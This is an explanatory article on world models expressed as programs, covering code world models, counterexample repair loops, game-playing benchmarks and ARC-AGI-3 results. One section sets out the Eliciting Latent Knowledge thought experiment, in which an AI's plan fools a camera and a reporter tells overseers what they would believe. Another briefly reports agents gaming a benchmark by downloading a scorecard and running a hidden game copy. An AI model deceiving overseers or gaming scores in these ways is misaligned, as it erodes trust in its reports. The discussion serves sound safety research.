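# World models written as code, probabilistic programs or equations

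## What a world model is, and why one might want to read it

A world model is the part of an AI system that predicts what an environment will do next, given its current state and an action. *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, traces the idea to an early control system by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, in which one module chose actions and a second learned to predict the next input from past inputs and actions. An agent with a world model can try out a plan before acting on it. It gives the model the current state and the first action, then feeds the predicted state back in with the second action, and so on to the end of the plan. It can then compare where different plans lead.

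The core of a world model is its transition function, which maps a state and an action to the next state. If the outcome is partly random, the function returns a probability distribution over next states. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *From Generation to Simulation*, write this as T: S × A → Π(S), where S is the set of states, A the set of actions and Π(S) the set of distributions over states. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from rewards, researchers often add a second function that predicts the reward. Usually the agent cannot observe the whole state (a camera, for example, shows only one side of a box), so the model must infer it from past observations and actions. If the model is a neural network, the inferred state is typically a long list of numbers, which its designers can print but may struggle to interpret.

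In most current systems, the transition function is a neural network, a function whose many numerical weights are learned in training. It can also be an equation, an ordinary program, or a probabilistic program, which makes random choices and which a user can condition on observations.

### One corridor, two models

Take a corridor of six cells, numbered 0 to 5. A key lies in cell 1, and a locked door stands between cells 3 and 4. An agent starts in cell 0 and has four actions: step left, step right, pick up the key, unlock the door. The whole transition function fits in ten lines of Python:

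```python
def step(pos, has_key, door_open, action):
    if action == "left":
        pos = max(pos - 1, 0)
    elif action == "right" and (pos != 3 or door_open):
        pos = min(pos + 1, 5)
    elif action == "pick_up" and pos == 1:
        has_key = True
    elif action == "unlock" and pos == 3 and has_key:
        door_open = True
    return pos, has_key, door_open
```

This is a code world model, a world model written as a program that people can run, read and edit. It is also legible, meaning a competent person can say what its terms refer to and predict its output. If the agent tries to unlock the door without the key, the condition in line 8 fails and nothing changes. A programmer can move the door one cell to the left by changing the 3 in lines 4 and 8 to a 2.

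Reading the code also reveals a mistake in the branch for stepping left. That branch never checks the door, so an agent that started in cell 5 would walk through the locked door into cell 3. No run that starts in cell 0 can expose this, because the agent has to open the door before it can reach the other side.

The same corridor can also be modelled by a neural network. Twelve input numbers encode the cell, the two flags and the action, a hidden layer has 32 units, and eight output numbers encode the next state, for a total of 680 weights. The 24 conceivable states and four actions give 96 cases, and an engineer can train the network until it matches the program on all of them, including the mistake. But no single weight represents the door, so the engineer has to produce new examples and train the network again to move the door. An investigator could still recover the rules by running all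 96 cases and tabulating the results, though this method fails when there are too many cases to run.

The program has a hidden advantage in this comparison because it was given the state as ready-made symbols. If it received camera images instead of three variables, another component would first have to turn the pixels into `pos` and `has_key`.

*Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning When We Can Read the World* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) uses a related term, "readable world model", for a representation of an environment's mechanisms that coding agents can examine and reason over. In the paper, this representation is the environment's own source code, which also determines the rewards, the observations and when an episode ends. Human oversight requires a model that people, not just coding agents, can read. This is probably a stricter requirement, because a language model can work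 through far more code than a person would care to check.

### Neural world models in 2026

Neural world models now handle environments that nobody has managed to write out by hand. Wang and colleagues sort them by what they predict: a compact internal state, the next frames of a video, or an abstract representation of the future that is never turned back into pictures. The Dreamer series grew out of the first approach. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) presented Dreamer 4, which has about two billion parameters and was the first agent to obtain diamonds in Minecraft from recorded play alone. The task takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions, and the agent practised only inside its own world model. Google DeepMind's Genie models generate scenes that a user can move through. *Genie 3* (Parker-Holder and Fruchter, 2025) described a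 version that produced 24 frames a second and had a visual memory of about one minute. Its successor appeared on 27 October 2026 and keeps a scene consistent for up to two minutes, according to The Indian Express' *What is Genie 4, Google's new world model that can simulate humans*. Google DeepMind's announcement page, *Genie 4*, lists limitations, including that continuous interaction lasts only a few minutes and that objects can shift or drift as a simulation runs.

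These systems give an overseer very little to query. Wang and colleagues reviewed 163 papers that built a world model and found six that let a user ask for the state of an entity or for a physical parameter while the model runs. (They counted unclear cases separately, so the true number may be somewhat higher.) In the corridor program, `door_open` stays true until some line changes it, and anyone can print it. In a frame-by-frame generator, an unlocked door stays unlocked only as long as the network retains that information, and the user finds out by walking back to look. Some models may not represent the door at all. Zidan and colleagues note that MuZero, a DeepMind system that reached superhuman play in several domains, learned a model that predicts only the quantities its planner needs.

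### The diamond in the vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a thought experiment in which good predictions are not enough for an overseer.

A building called the SmartVault holds a diamond, which a camera watches. The building's many actuators are too intricate for a person to operate, so an AI system operates them. A predictor takes the camera's view so far and a candidate sequence of actions, and outputs the video that the camera will show. People judge from such videos whether the diamond looks safe, and a search procedure picks the actions whose predicted video they would rate best. But a plan that swaps the diamond for a fake, or tampers with the camera, can yield exactly the same video as a plan that stops the thief, so the search would rank the two plans equally. More cameras would help for a while, but Christiano and colleagues do not want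 to depend on them, partly because a sophisticated enough plan might fool every sensor, and partly because owners who keep adding sensors to guard against their own security system are already in a bad position.

Yet something in the predictor's computation must have tracked the tampering, or it could not have got the later frames right. This is all that "knowing" about the tampering means here. So the owners might attach a second output to the predictor, called a reporter, which shares the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still on the pedestal. They can train the reporter only on action sequences simple enough for people to follow, because those are the cases where they are sure of the answer.

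Two very different reporters would pass that training. The direct translator takes what the predictor's computation has settled about the diamond and converts it into human terms. The human simulator takes the predicted video and works out what a person watching it would believe. On the easy cases their answers coincide. When the camera has a perfect fake in front of it, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone and the human simulator answers that all is well. Labelling errors make matters worse, because the human simulator reproduces them and so scores higher in training. The problem of eliciting latent knowledge is to find a training method that yields the direct translator. (Which of the two a preference for simple models would favour is a separate and difficult question.)

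Christiano and colleagues treat the problem as a game between a builder, who proposes a training method, and a breaker, who describes a possible world in which it fails. In one round, the builder has a trusted person operate the vault by hand, try to fool the onlookers and then label the data, since the operator knows what happened. The breaker then describes a reporter that checks for every trick a human could have devised. This reporter passes the training but misses an attack that relies on a fact about transistors that no human knows.

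The builder next proposes that AI assistants help people do science until their understanding catches up with the predictor's. The breaker replies that gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights step by step to reduce its errors, may acquire some kinds of knowledge with far less computation than anything that resembles science. Producing the explanation could then take much more computation than producing the predictor. Christiano and colleagues want a competitive solution, one that needs only a little more computation than training the system without any safeguard.

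As a last resort, people might adopt whichever model of the world predicts best and use it to help label the videos. But that model may contain nothing that corresponds to a diamond.

### Ontology mismatch

A model's ontology is the set of things, properties and relations that the model uses to describe the world. An ontology mismatch occurs when an AI's model and a human's model divide the world into different things.

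The corridor gives a small example. An agent that starts in cell 0 never loses the key once it has it and never opens the door without it, so its progress has three stages: no key, key in hand, and door open. A learner that sees only such runs could replace the two flags with a single variable that takes the values 0, 1 and 2, and still predict every run correctly. No variable in its model would stand for having the key, but the translation is easy, because the agent has the key if the value is at least 1. Translation is still easy in an example from Christiano and colleagues, where the human model has one entry for the diamond's location and the predictor has an entry for every point in space, recording what is there. A loop over the points finds the diamond's location.

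Other mismatches would be harder to overcome. A system might forecast societies from principles that never refer to what any individual believes or wants. Christiano and colleagues consider the popular image of an AI that models the world as atoms, while people think in solid objects, useful for building examples but not very likely. They worry most about messy differences, where the machine's categories are neither finer nor coarser than ours and might not look like categories to a human. Their evidence was that, as of 2021, researchers could recognise some structures inside large language models but could not interpret a great deal of the rest.

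To simplify the problem, Christiano and colleagues assume that the predictor works by inference in a Bayes net, a diagram of variables with arrows that mark which depends on which. This assumption gives the owners an explicit, structured model from the start, but they still face the translation problem. Christiano and colleagues compare them to people who have received the source code of the universe from aliens, with enough computing power to run it. The code contains everything, but matching its parts to everyday things might still take years, even if the right match would look obvious once found. A world model written as a program can likewise be complete, correct and open to inspection but still hard to understand.

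### The argument in four premises

Suppose, though, that the vault's predictor were a program like the corridor's, with one variable for the diamond's location and another for whatever is in front of the camera. The owners would need no reporter, because they could run the program on a proposed plan and look at the first variable, whatever the predicted video showed. Several safety proposals build on this hope. The four premises below are a reconstruction of the reasoning behind it, and particular authors would word them differently or hold only some of them.

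1. Some program small enough to read captures the relevant dynamics.
2. A search can find that program from data.
3. The program's terms mean what a reader takes them to mean.
4. A system that uses the program performs well enough for people to choose it.

If all four hold, overseers can check an AI system's predictions in terms they share with it, at a price that someone will pay.

The first premise depends largely on what counts as "relevant". A program for the vault can ignore the dust on the floor, but it has to include whatever a thief, or the AI system itself, could exploit. The transistor attack suggests that there may be many such things.

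The second premise is a separate claim, because a short program may exist that no practical search would find. The data may also fail to distinguish between programs. For example, the faulty corridor program and a corrected one fit runs that begin in cell 0 equally well.

As for the third, nothing in Python ties the name `door_open` to a door. A program could compute a variable called `diamond_location` from the camera image alone, and it would then still be a human simulator, despite the variable's name.

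The fourth premise concerns how much performance, money or time people give up by insisting on a legible model. Christiano and colleagues fear that if opaque systems turn out to be very effective, someone will deploy them even at significant risk, and a readable but far less competitive alternative would do little to prevent it. This premise is connected to the first, because the obvious way to make a written model more accurate is to add to it, and every addition gives the reader more to read.

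## Environment dynamics written as ordinary code

Finding a program that fits an environment used to mean testing candidates one by one, and the number of candidates grows exponentially with the length of the program. Researchers kept the search manageable by designing small languages that could express little beyond, for example, the collision rules of a video game (Ahmed, Tenenbaum and colleagues, *Synthesizing world models for bilevel planning*, 2025). A language model trained on large amounts of code can instead propose a plausible Python program at once, which a computer can then test against data. *WorldCoder, a Model-Based LLM Agent* (Tang, Key and Ellis, 2024) and *Generating Code World Models with Large Language Models* (Dainese, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2024) independently reported world models of this kind.

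The name "code world model" has since acquired another meaning. In *CWM*, Meta's FAIR CodeGen team (2025) released Code World Model, a language model with 32 billion parameters whose training data included records of Python programs as they ran. Given a program, it predicts line by line which statement runs next and what value each variable then has. Here the environment is the code and the model of it is in the network's weights, whereas for Tang and Dainese's groups the model itself is code and the environment can be a puzzle game or a simulated robot. Rahmani (2026), in *Debugging Code World Models*, found that Meta's network makes mistakes a Python interpreter would not. On tests that chained five operations, it was right every time for numbers, lists and other non-text data, but only 25 per cent of the time for strings of text.

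### The counterexample loop

Most systems of this kind share a loop with five steps.

1. The agent acts in the environment, at first more or less at random, and stores every transition: the state, the action, the next state, the reward, and whether the episode ended.
2. A language model reads a sample of the transitions and writes two Python functions, one for the next state and one for the reward.
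3. An ordinary interpreter runs both functions on all the stored transitions.
4. If a prediction is wrong, the language model receives its own program together with the failed case, called a counterexample, and writes a new version.
5. When a version passes, a planner searches through it for a sequence of actions that leads to reward. The agent carries out the plan, and any outcome that differs from the prediction becomes a new counterexample.

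The language model writes a simulator instead of acting as one. Planning with that program is ordinary computation, and Dainese and colleagues measured it as four to six orders of magnitude faster than asking a language model to predict each step.

The corridor with the key and the locked door shows how a repair works. Suppose the agent has to reach cell 5, and its first random moves never take it past cell 2. A reasonable first draft has no door in it:

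```python
def step(pos, has_key, door_open, action):
    if action == "left":
        pos = max(pos - 1, 0)
    elif action == "right":
        pos = min(pos + 1, 5)
    return pos, has_key, door_open
```

The planner proposes stepping right until the agent reaches cell 5, but the agent stops moving in cell 3. The program predicted `(4, False, False)` and the environment returned `(3, False, False)`, so this transition goes back to the language model as a counterexample. The smallest repair is to change line 4 to `elif action == "right" and pos != 3`, which puts a permanent wall after cell 3. This version fits everything the agent has seen so far, but it is useless because no sequence of actions can reach cell 5, and an agent that relied on it would have no reason to try anything further.

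### Optimism as a constraint

WorldCoder, the system of Tang and colleagues, rules out the permanent wall by imposing a second constraint on the program. Write T̂ for the program's transition function, R̂ for its reward function, D for the stored data and c for the current goal. The two constraints are:

- **Fit the data.** For every stored transition from s to s′ under action a, with reward r and end-of-episode flag d, T̂(s, a) = s′ and R̂(c)(s, a, s′) = (r, d).
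- **Be optimistic.** From the initial state there is some sequence of actions that, according to T̂ and R̂, ends the episode with a reward above zero.

The wall satisfies the first constraint and violates the second, so the language model has to write something else. The state has a flag called `door_open` and there is an action called `unlock`, so it may guess that unlocking in cell 3 opens the door:

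```python
    elif action == "right" and (pos != 3 or door_open):
        pos = min(pos + 1, 5)
    elif action == "unlock" and pos == 3:
        door_open = True
```

The agent can now plan to unlock the door and then step right twice. It tries this, but the door stays shut, which gives the next counterexample. The language model adds `and has_key` to the unlocking condition. Under the revised program, the goal is unreachable until the model also guesses how to get a key. After the agent tries to pick one up in a few wrong cells, the model is left with the condition `pos == 1`, which fits the data. The program is now the same as the ten-line original. It still has the faulty branch for stepping left, since no transition in the data contradicts it.

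An optimistic program is useful even when it is wrong. If the agent follows its plan in a deterministic environment, either the plan works or a step fails and provides a counterexample to the program. Tang and colleagues prove that the agent reaches one of these outcomes in at most as many actions as there are states, which is 24 in the corridor, whereas random exploration can take exponentially longer. The proof assumes, without any guarantee, that the language model always writes a program that meets both constraints.

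Tang and colleagues report such a run from a grid game in which an agent must unlock a door and pick up a box behind it. The agent first learned only how to turn. It then tried to walk through the locked door, step onto the key, and pick up the box while still holding the key. The language model corrected the program after these failures. WorldCoder learned the game in no more than 100 actions, but failed without the optimism constraint. PPO, a standard deep reinforcement learning algorithm, also failed, even after 300 million actions.

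On Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets, WorldCoder built its model from the first 50 actions, while deep reinforcement learning took more than a million steps to learn levels with two boxes. The language model calls cost about $15. The comparison somewhat favours WorldCoder because GPT-4, which wrote the program, had almost certainly read descriptions of Sokoban in training, as Tang and colleagues acknowledge. The agent also received each level as a list of named objects with coordinates, which an object detector would have to supply in a real scene. Still, knowing about Sokoban was not enough to play it well, since a language model that chose the moves directly solved about 15 per cent of the basic levels.

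### Generate, improve, fix

The loop does not specify which draft to repair next. Each repair adds another program, and the one that fits the most data may never lead to a perfect program. WorldCoder treats the choice as a multi-armed bandit problem. A draft that explains a fraction h of the data starts with a Beta(1 + 5h, 1 + 5(1 − h)) distribution over its chance of yielding a perfect program at the next repair. The system draws a number from each draft's distribution and repairs the draft with the highest draw. Each failed repair lowers that draft's estimated chance of success, so the system gradually shifts to drafts it has tried to repair fewer times.

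Dainese and colleagues replaced this with GIF-MCTS, a Monte Carlo tree search with three moves (generate, improve and fix). The search spends more effort on branches that have scored well but still samples the others. "Generate" keeps the first few lines of a draft and asks the language model to write the rest afresh. "Improve" shows the model the whole program with one wrong prediction and asks it to explain the error before rewriting. "Fix" allows up to three attempts to repair a program that crashes, which would otherwise score zero and drop out of the search even if its only fault were a typing error.

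The method was tested on 18 standard reinforcement learning environments. For each one, the language model received a written description and, in most cases, ten recorded episodes, five from random play and five from moderately good play. Accuracy is scored on each transition, with a third of the credit each for correctly predicting the next state, the reward and the end-of-episode flag. Return measures how well a planner performs using the generated program, on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is the same planner using the true environment.

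| Language model | Search method | Accuracy (discrete actions) | Return (discrete) | Accuracy (continuous actions) | Return (continuous) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, 50 calls | GIF-MCTS | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.35 | 0.22 |
| Llama 3 70B, 50 calls | WorldCoder | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.32 | 0.19 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, 10 calls | GIF-MCTS | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.40 | 0.26 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, 10 calls | WorldCoder | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.24 | 0.20 |

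Whether actions are discrete or continuous matters much more than the choice of search. With discrete actions, such as "push left" or "push right", the programs came fairly close to the true environment. They were less accurate with continuous actions, such as the torques on a simulated robot's joints. A program would score roughly 0.35 in accuracy if it got the end-of-episode flag right every time and everything else wrong. For the two hardest environments, which simulate a humanoid body, Llama 3 never produced a program that ran. Dainese and colleagues also trained a conventional learner on the same few episodes, and it did worse than the programs on the discrete environments but better on the continuous ones.

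Both language models are now old, and newer ones would presumably raise these figures. But part of the difficulty is missing information, which better coding skill would do little to fix. A simulated humanoid moves according to a physics engine with thousands of lines of code, and ten episodes plus a page of documentation do not determine what those lines contain. Dainese and colleagues suggest letting the program call a physics simulator, which would help where one already exists.

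### Playing games from the rulebook

Board and card games suit the method because their rules are discrete and already written down. In *Code World Models for General Game Playing* (Google DeepMind, 2025; ICLR 2026), Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the rules of a game in English and five recorded games between random players. The model translated the rules into Python functions for the legal moves, the effect of a move, what each player can see, and the payoffs. Each recorded transition became a set of automatic tests, and the model repaired the program until all tests passed or it had used up its calls. Monte Carlo tree search then chose the moves, running 1,000 simulated continuations before each one.

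The opponent was Gemini 2.5 Pro itself, which had the same rules and recordings but chose its moves directly. Four of the ten games were newly invented, so the language model could not have seen them in training. On the five games without hidden information, the synthesis produced a correct program every time, and the program-based player beat direct play every time. It was also roughly even with a player that searched through the game's true code, which means that the translation from English had weakened its play little or not at all. Aguilar Martín (2026), in *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*, later repeated the comparison on a small scale with OpenAI's models. The program-based player won at Connect Four by 29 games to 1, and the language model calls for the whole project cost about $2.

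Planning is harder when information is hidden. In poker, a player searching ahead has to assume something about the opponent's cards. Lehrach and colleagues had the language model write another program, an inference function, which takes what the player has seen and done and proposes a complete history of the game, including the deal. A test replays this history through the world model and checks that it reproduces what the player saw. A function that passes proposes only deals that could have happened, though not necessarily in the right proportions, so it might propose a rare hand as often as a common one.

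In the "open deck" version of the experiment, the recordings included everyone's cards, revealed after the fact. In the "closed deck" version they never did, so nobody could check the hidden states against the truth. The only remaining test was whether a history proposed from the observations would reproduce those observations. The written rules and a fixed set of function names kept the language model from inventing an arbitrary hidden world that passed this test. Accuracy dropped, but play remained strong, and it improved in a new game called Hand of War. Lehrach and colleagues suspect that the language model, which didn't have to match the true hidden states, invented a simpler one. If they are right, this is a mild case of ontology mismatch, in which a program plays well but its hidden variables need not be the ones the game's designers had in mind.

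With an open deck, the program-based player beat or matched Gemini 2.5 Pro in four of the five games with hidden information and lost at Hand of War, bringing its total to nine of the ten games. It played gin rummy poorly and won mostly because Gemini 2.5 Pro kept forfeiting by failing to produce a valid move in time. Gemini 2.5 Pro is also well behind the language models of late 2026. All ten games came with a rulebook, whereas players in the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark have to discover the rules.

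### Planning on two levels

A perfect program does not help if the planner cannot search far enough ahead. WorldCoder's model of Sokoban was sound, but its planner could not solve levels with five or more boxes. TheoryCoder, a system by Ahmed and colleagues, makes a high-level plan first and then fills in the details, much as people tend to decide to take a train before working out how to reach the platform.

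The upper level consists of abstract actions with preconditions and effects, written in PDDL, a standard language for planning problems. For instance, the effect of `move_to agent flag` is that the agent and the flag overlap. A fast off-the-shelf planner combines these actions into a plan. The lower level is a Python transition function that a language model writes and repairs in the usual way. A breadth-first search through this function finds the keystrokes that produce each abstract action's effect. Because the search handles one abstract action at a time, it only has to look a short way ahead. When a plan fails and the cause is unclear from the logs, the system tries other abstract actions whose preconditions hold, to produce a counterexample. The repair prompt also includes the abstract action's name as a hint about which part of the code to change.

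On five Sokoban levels, TheoryCoder needed only one call to GPT-4o, which wrote a transition function on the first level that TheoryCoder reused on the other four. OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model at the time, planned directly and solved one of the five levels with 25 calls. In Push Boulders, a game about clearing poisons out of a maze, TheoryCoder solved four levels with one call, while o1 solved one level with 19 calls.

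TheoryCoder learned only the transition function, however. Ahmed and colleagues wrote the abstract actions by hand, together with the Python tests for whether an effect holds. They argue that people also come to a new game with ideas such as "move to". The handwritten layer is attractive to an overseer because a person chose its terms and the tests tie each term to conditions on the underlying state, but someone has to write it again for every new domain.

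### The cost of one large program

Lehrach and colleagues used all 500 language model calls they allowed for gin rummy, and the resulting program still got more than a fifth of the test transitions wrong. Leduc poker, a tiny version of poker, took about four calls. The researchers attribute the difficulty to gin rummy's scoring, in which players knock, lay off cards, count the leftover cards and check for an undercut, with separate conditions for each step.

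The more rules a program has, the less likely a language model is to get them all right. As a rough illustration, if the model gets each rule right 95 per cent of the time, independently of the others, a program with 20 rules has about a 36 per cent chance of being entirely correct, and one with 100 rules has about a 0.6 per cent chance. Feedback improves these odds, but in most of these systems each repair rewrites the whole program, so it can break a rule that used to work. A mostly accurate program can also still perform poorly. In a simplified monster-fighting game, Dainese and colleagues obtained one program with an accuracy of 0.71 but a return of only 0.31. When the accuracy reached 1, so did the return.

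*PatchWorld* (Bai, Guo and colleagues, 2026) guards against harmful repairs by accepting a new version of a program only if it makes fewer or milder errors on a separate set of recordings. Each environment took 17 to 28 calls and 300,000 to 500,000 tokens, which is affordable. But the repair loop depends on a decent first draft. The repairs removed 79 per cent of the errors with one language model but only 12 per cent with another. A different approach is to combine the predictions of many small programs instead of relying on a single large one.

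### Right about the next step, wrong about the plan

Every system above accepts a program because it predicts recorded transitions correctly. Aguilar Martín shows how a player that plans with such a program can still lose. The game was a small battle on a five-by-five board, with an added tiebreak that awards the win on material if the game reaches its length limit. Random players rarely get that far, so the tiebreak decides only 2.5 per cent of their games, but it decides about half of the games between competent players. Aguilar Martín left the tiebreak out of the written rules. When none of the sampled games ended in a tiebreak, the program passed with 100 per cent accuracy, and it was right about more than 98 per cent of the states its own planner visited. Over 4,800 games, a player with an equivalent model won 40.4 per cent against an opponent with the true rules, compared with 49.5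 per cent in an even match.

If a rule comes up in a fraction q of random games, a test on N games misses it with probability (1 − q)^N. The expected harm is that probability times the loss in play, here 9.1 percentage points. With q at 2.5 per cent, five random games would miss the rule 88 per cent of the time, and a hundred would miss it 8 per cent. Aguilar Martín supplied extra transitions, including ones chosen to show the missing tiebreak rule in action, but neither the large nor the small GPT-5.4 model inferred the rule and added it to the program. Both translated only the rules they were given.

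This seems at odds with WorldCoder, where GPT-4 worked out locked doors from a few failures. The reason may be that doors and keys, unlike an arbitrary tiebreak, are familiar from many other games, but neither study tests this. Testing on competent play did help. Aguilar Martín built another game by hand, with a faulty inference function that passed all 8,156 checks from random play and then lost every match. Replacing one of the 2,000 random test games with a game by a competent planner was enough to expose the fault. This remedy requires a trusted planner, which needs the true rules, and those may not be available outside games.

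PatchWorld offers different evidence for the same gap. Its seven environments communicate in text, and include household chores, online shopping and the word game Wordle. The text leaves out some of the environment's state, such as what is inside a closed drawer, so each program keeps an estimate of the hidden state, uses it to predict the next text, and corrects it once the real text arrives. Bai and colleagues compared these programs with versions that also look up memorised texts from the training data. The lookup raised the word overlap between predicted and actual text from 0.57 to 0.69, but this did not help an agent choose better actions. When the agent used the predictions to choose among up to eight possible next actions, the lookup lowered its success rate from 76.4 to 72.9 per cent.

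The drop is weaker evidence than it looks, because about two thirds of it comes from the maze environment, where every method's score is a multiple of one sixth and the result may depend on very few mazes. A neural predictor in the same study is clearer evidence that high word overlap does not ensure success. It had by far the best overlap, at 0.85, but the agent using it succeeded only 63.5 per cent of the time. The same agent succeeded 74.4 per cent of the time without any world model, so even the better program added only two points.

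*VisualPatchWorld* (Xiong et al., 2026) changed what the program has to fit. The system first runs short experiments to identify the kind of motion involved, such as free movement or an object that moves only while gripped. It then tunes the numbers in a matching program so that predictions stay accurate over many steps, with each prediction feeding the next. On four simulated control tasks, planners using these programs succeeded 69 per cent of the time, 23.5 percentage points more than with the best earlier kind of code world model. Success at reaching with a robot arm rose from 8 to 72 per cent. Success at pushing an object, which depends heavily on the details of contact, reached only 22 per cent. Letting the planner check its most promising plans in the true physics engine closed most of that gap, but an agent with access to that engine has little need for the program.

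## What a written program adds to a capable agent

Every system described so far builds its agent around a program. A capable language model might play just as well from notes in plain English, or with no written model at all. Writing the program would then be extra work that is useful only to someone overseeing the agent. In 2026 several groups tested whether the program helps the agent play, using the same set of games, called ARC-AGI-3.

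### Games without instructions

*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) presents its games as a test of how efficiently a player can make sense of something new. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours and has at most seven actions: five keys, an undo, and a click on any cell. The player isn't told what the keys do or what counts as winning. The games avoid letters, numbers and familiar symbols, and nothing changes until the player acts. Each game has at least six levels. The first is easy, and later levels are harder and combine the rules of earlier ones. The foundation has published 25 games, with 183 levels in total, and keeps others back for official tests. People can solve all the games, whereas the best AI systems scored below 1 per cent in March 2026.

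The score, relative human action efficiency, is higher when a player finishes levels in fewer actions. *Tycho* (Lehmann, Aioanei and Vahdati, 2026) gives the formula. If first-time human players typically needed *h* actions to finish a level and the agent needed *a*, the level scores 100 × (*h*/*a*)², capped at 115. An unfinished level scores zero. The game's score is the average of its level scores, weighted by level number and capped at the percentage of levels the agent finished, weighted the same way.

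For example, suppose people needed 10, 20 and 30 actions to finish the three levels of a game. An agent finishes level 1 in 20 actions and level 2 in 16, but never finishes level 3. Its score for level 1 is 100 × (10/20)² = 25. Its score for level 2 would be 156, but the limit reduces it to 115. The weighted average is (1 × 25 + 2 × 115 + 3 × 0) / 6 = 42.5. If the agent had finished level 1 in 10 actions, the average would have been 55, but its score for the game would have been limited to 50 because the finished levels carry half the total weight.

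The score counts only the actions an agent takes in the game, not the hours it may spend thinking or the thousands of plans it may search in a simulator it has written. This should favour agents with a good world model.

Without a written program, even strong language models did badly at first. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* (2026) drew on 160 recorded games by the two models, which had scored 0.43 and 0.18 per cent. Often a model noticed what an action did but never worked out a general rule, or it mistook the game for a familiar one such as Tetris. In one game, Opus 4.7 finished the first level in 37 actions using the mistaken theory that a click teleports the character. It then got stuck on the second level, which required it to push shapes into place. If it had written the theory as a program and run it on the recorded moves, it might have found the mistake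 earlier.

### Text against code

In May 2026, Rodionov built an agent of this kind around Codex, OpenAI's coding agent (*Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents*). The agent kept its world model in Python files. Rodionov prompted it to check the files against all past observations after every change, to replace special cases with shared rules, and to test plans in the model first. With GPT-5.5, the agent solved 15 of the 25 public games, with a mean score of 58.12 per cent. With GPT-5.4, it solved eight and scored 41.29 per cent. In earlier trials, some agents had used workarounds. One appears to have downloaded a published scorecard for its game, and another to have started a second copy of the game to try moves that would not count. Rodionov discarded those results and closed the loopholes.

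Since this agent combined several methods, its score could not show which of them mattered. In July, Rodionov (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, compared four versions of a simpler agent:

- The text version keeps a description of the game in prose. It can still run short scripts, but it does not have to maintain a simulator.
- The executable version must also maintain a world model and a planner as code, in whatever form it likes.
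- The simplification version receives further prompts, between stretches of play, to merge special cases into general rules.
- The verification version adds a fixed set of functions and ready-made programs that check the model by replay.

Replay verification starts from the first frame of every recorded attempt, runs the agent's program through the recorded actions, and compares each predicted frame with the real one. All 4,096 cells must match. Passing shows only that the program fits the recorded attempts, which the faulty corridor program also did. The agent was responsible for running these checks, and nothing stopped it from acting on a program that had failed.

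Each version played every public game once with each of two language models at two levels of reasoning effort, which is how much a model thinks before it answers. The table gives the mean scores, with the total tokens used over all 25 games in brackets, in millions. Tokens are weighted by price, so cheaper input tokens count for less than output tokens.

| Model and effort | Text | Executable | Simplification | Verification |
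|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.16 (81) | 33.54 (66) | 30.60 (127) | 39.16 (148) |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 40.67 (98) | 44.72 (104) | 53.10 (177) | 53.72 (204) |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.85 (63) | 51.16 (54) | 58.35 (138) | 65.64 (205) |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 72.51 (68) | 69.70 (74) | 73.09 (163) | 74.78 (222) |

With GPT-5.5, the text version beat the plain executable version at both effort levels. Rodionov suspects that maintaining a simulator took effort away from playing the game. The verification version scored highest in every row, sometimes by a small margin, and used 1.8 to 3.3 times as many tokens as the text version. A better model or more effort often made a bigger difference than the choice of version. The average score across the four versions rose from 34 in the first row to 73 in the last.

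Rodionov then ran the text and verification versions with a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol. At extra high effort, the verification version finished all 183 levels and scored 98.97, while the text version missed five levels and scored 92.34. At maximum effort, both versions finished every level, with the verification version scoring 98.77 and the text version 95.97. The text version took 10,111 actions, 41 per cent fewer than the human baseline. So a strong enough model could complete these games without having to maintain a program. The verification version took fewer actions, 7,758, but used more than three times as many tokens.

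These results come from one run per game and condition, and a single run can go badly wrong. With GPT-5.5 at extra high effort, the verification version scored 4.76 on a game where it had scored between 48 and 100 in the other three settings. A perfect score on that game would have raised its mean by 3.8 points, more than its lead over the text version in this setting. The fixed functions and templates, which only the verification version received, may also explain part of its lead.

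All 25 games are public, and the foundation considers them easier than the ones it keeps private. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were released after the games and may have been trained on them, although Rodionov hid the benchmark's name from the agents. Lehmann and colleagues note that GPT-5.6 Sol's training data reportedly ends in February 2026, a month before most of the games were released, which makes contamination less likely but does not rule it out.

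*Schema* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found a larger benefit from code. On the ten public games that take people the most actions, its agent, which used Claude Opus 4.8, scored 72.9 with an executable model and 58.8 when it had to use prose instead. In one level, the player has to fit pieces together without overlaps. The prose agent kept reconsidering how the pieces connect and took 1,219 actions, while the agent with a program enumerated the possible arrangements and took 279. The difference from Rodionov's results may be partly due to the harder games and partly due to the agent's tools for checking and planning, which were built to work on programs.

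### Accurate programs and good play

An agent can have a program but barely use it. Lehmann and colleagues compared four policies for when an agent should write a program, again with Claude Opus 4.8 and the 25 public games. "Accuracy" in the table is the share of observed changes that the program predicted correctly just before the agent acted, counting only cells where it made a prediction.

| Policy | Score | Accuracy | Estimated cost |
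|---|---|---|---|
| No program | 79.07 | – | $5,660 |
| The player writes a program if it wants one | 85.36 | 13.9% | $7,270 |
| The player can ask a second agent to write it | 88.49 | 16.2% | $5,780 |
| The second agent repairs the program after every failed check | 83.07 | 88.1% | $8,030 |

Of the three policies that used programs, the one with the most accurate programs scored lowest. This may be partly because repairing the programs used many calls to the language model, and five of its games ended when they reached the limit on calls. Its programs also ran successfully before only 52 per cent of actions, and the accuracy figure covers only those actions. The ranking of the three policies is uncertain. When Lehmann and colleagues resampled the games to see how much the results depended on the particular mix, only the advantage of the second agent on request over no program held up.

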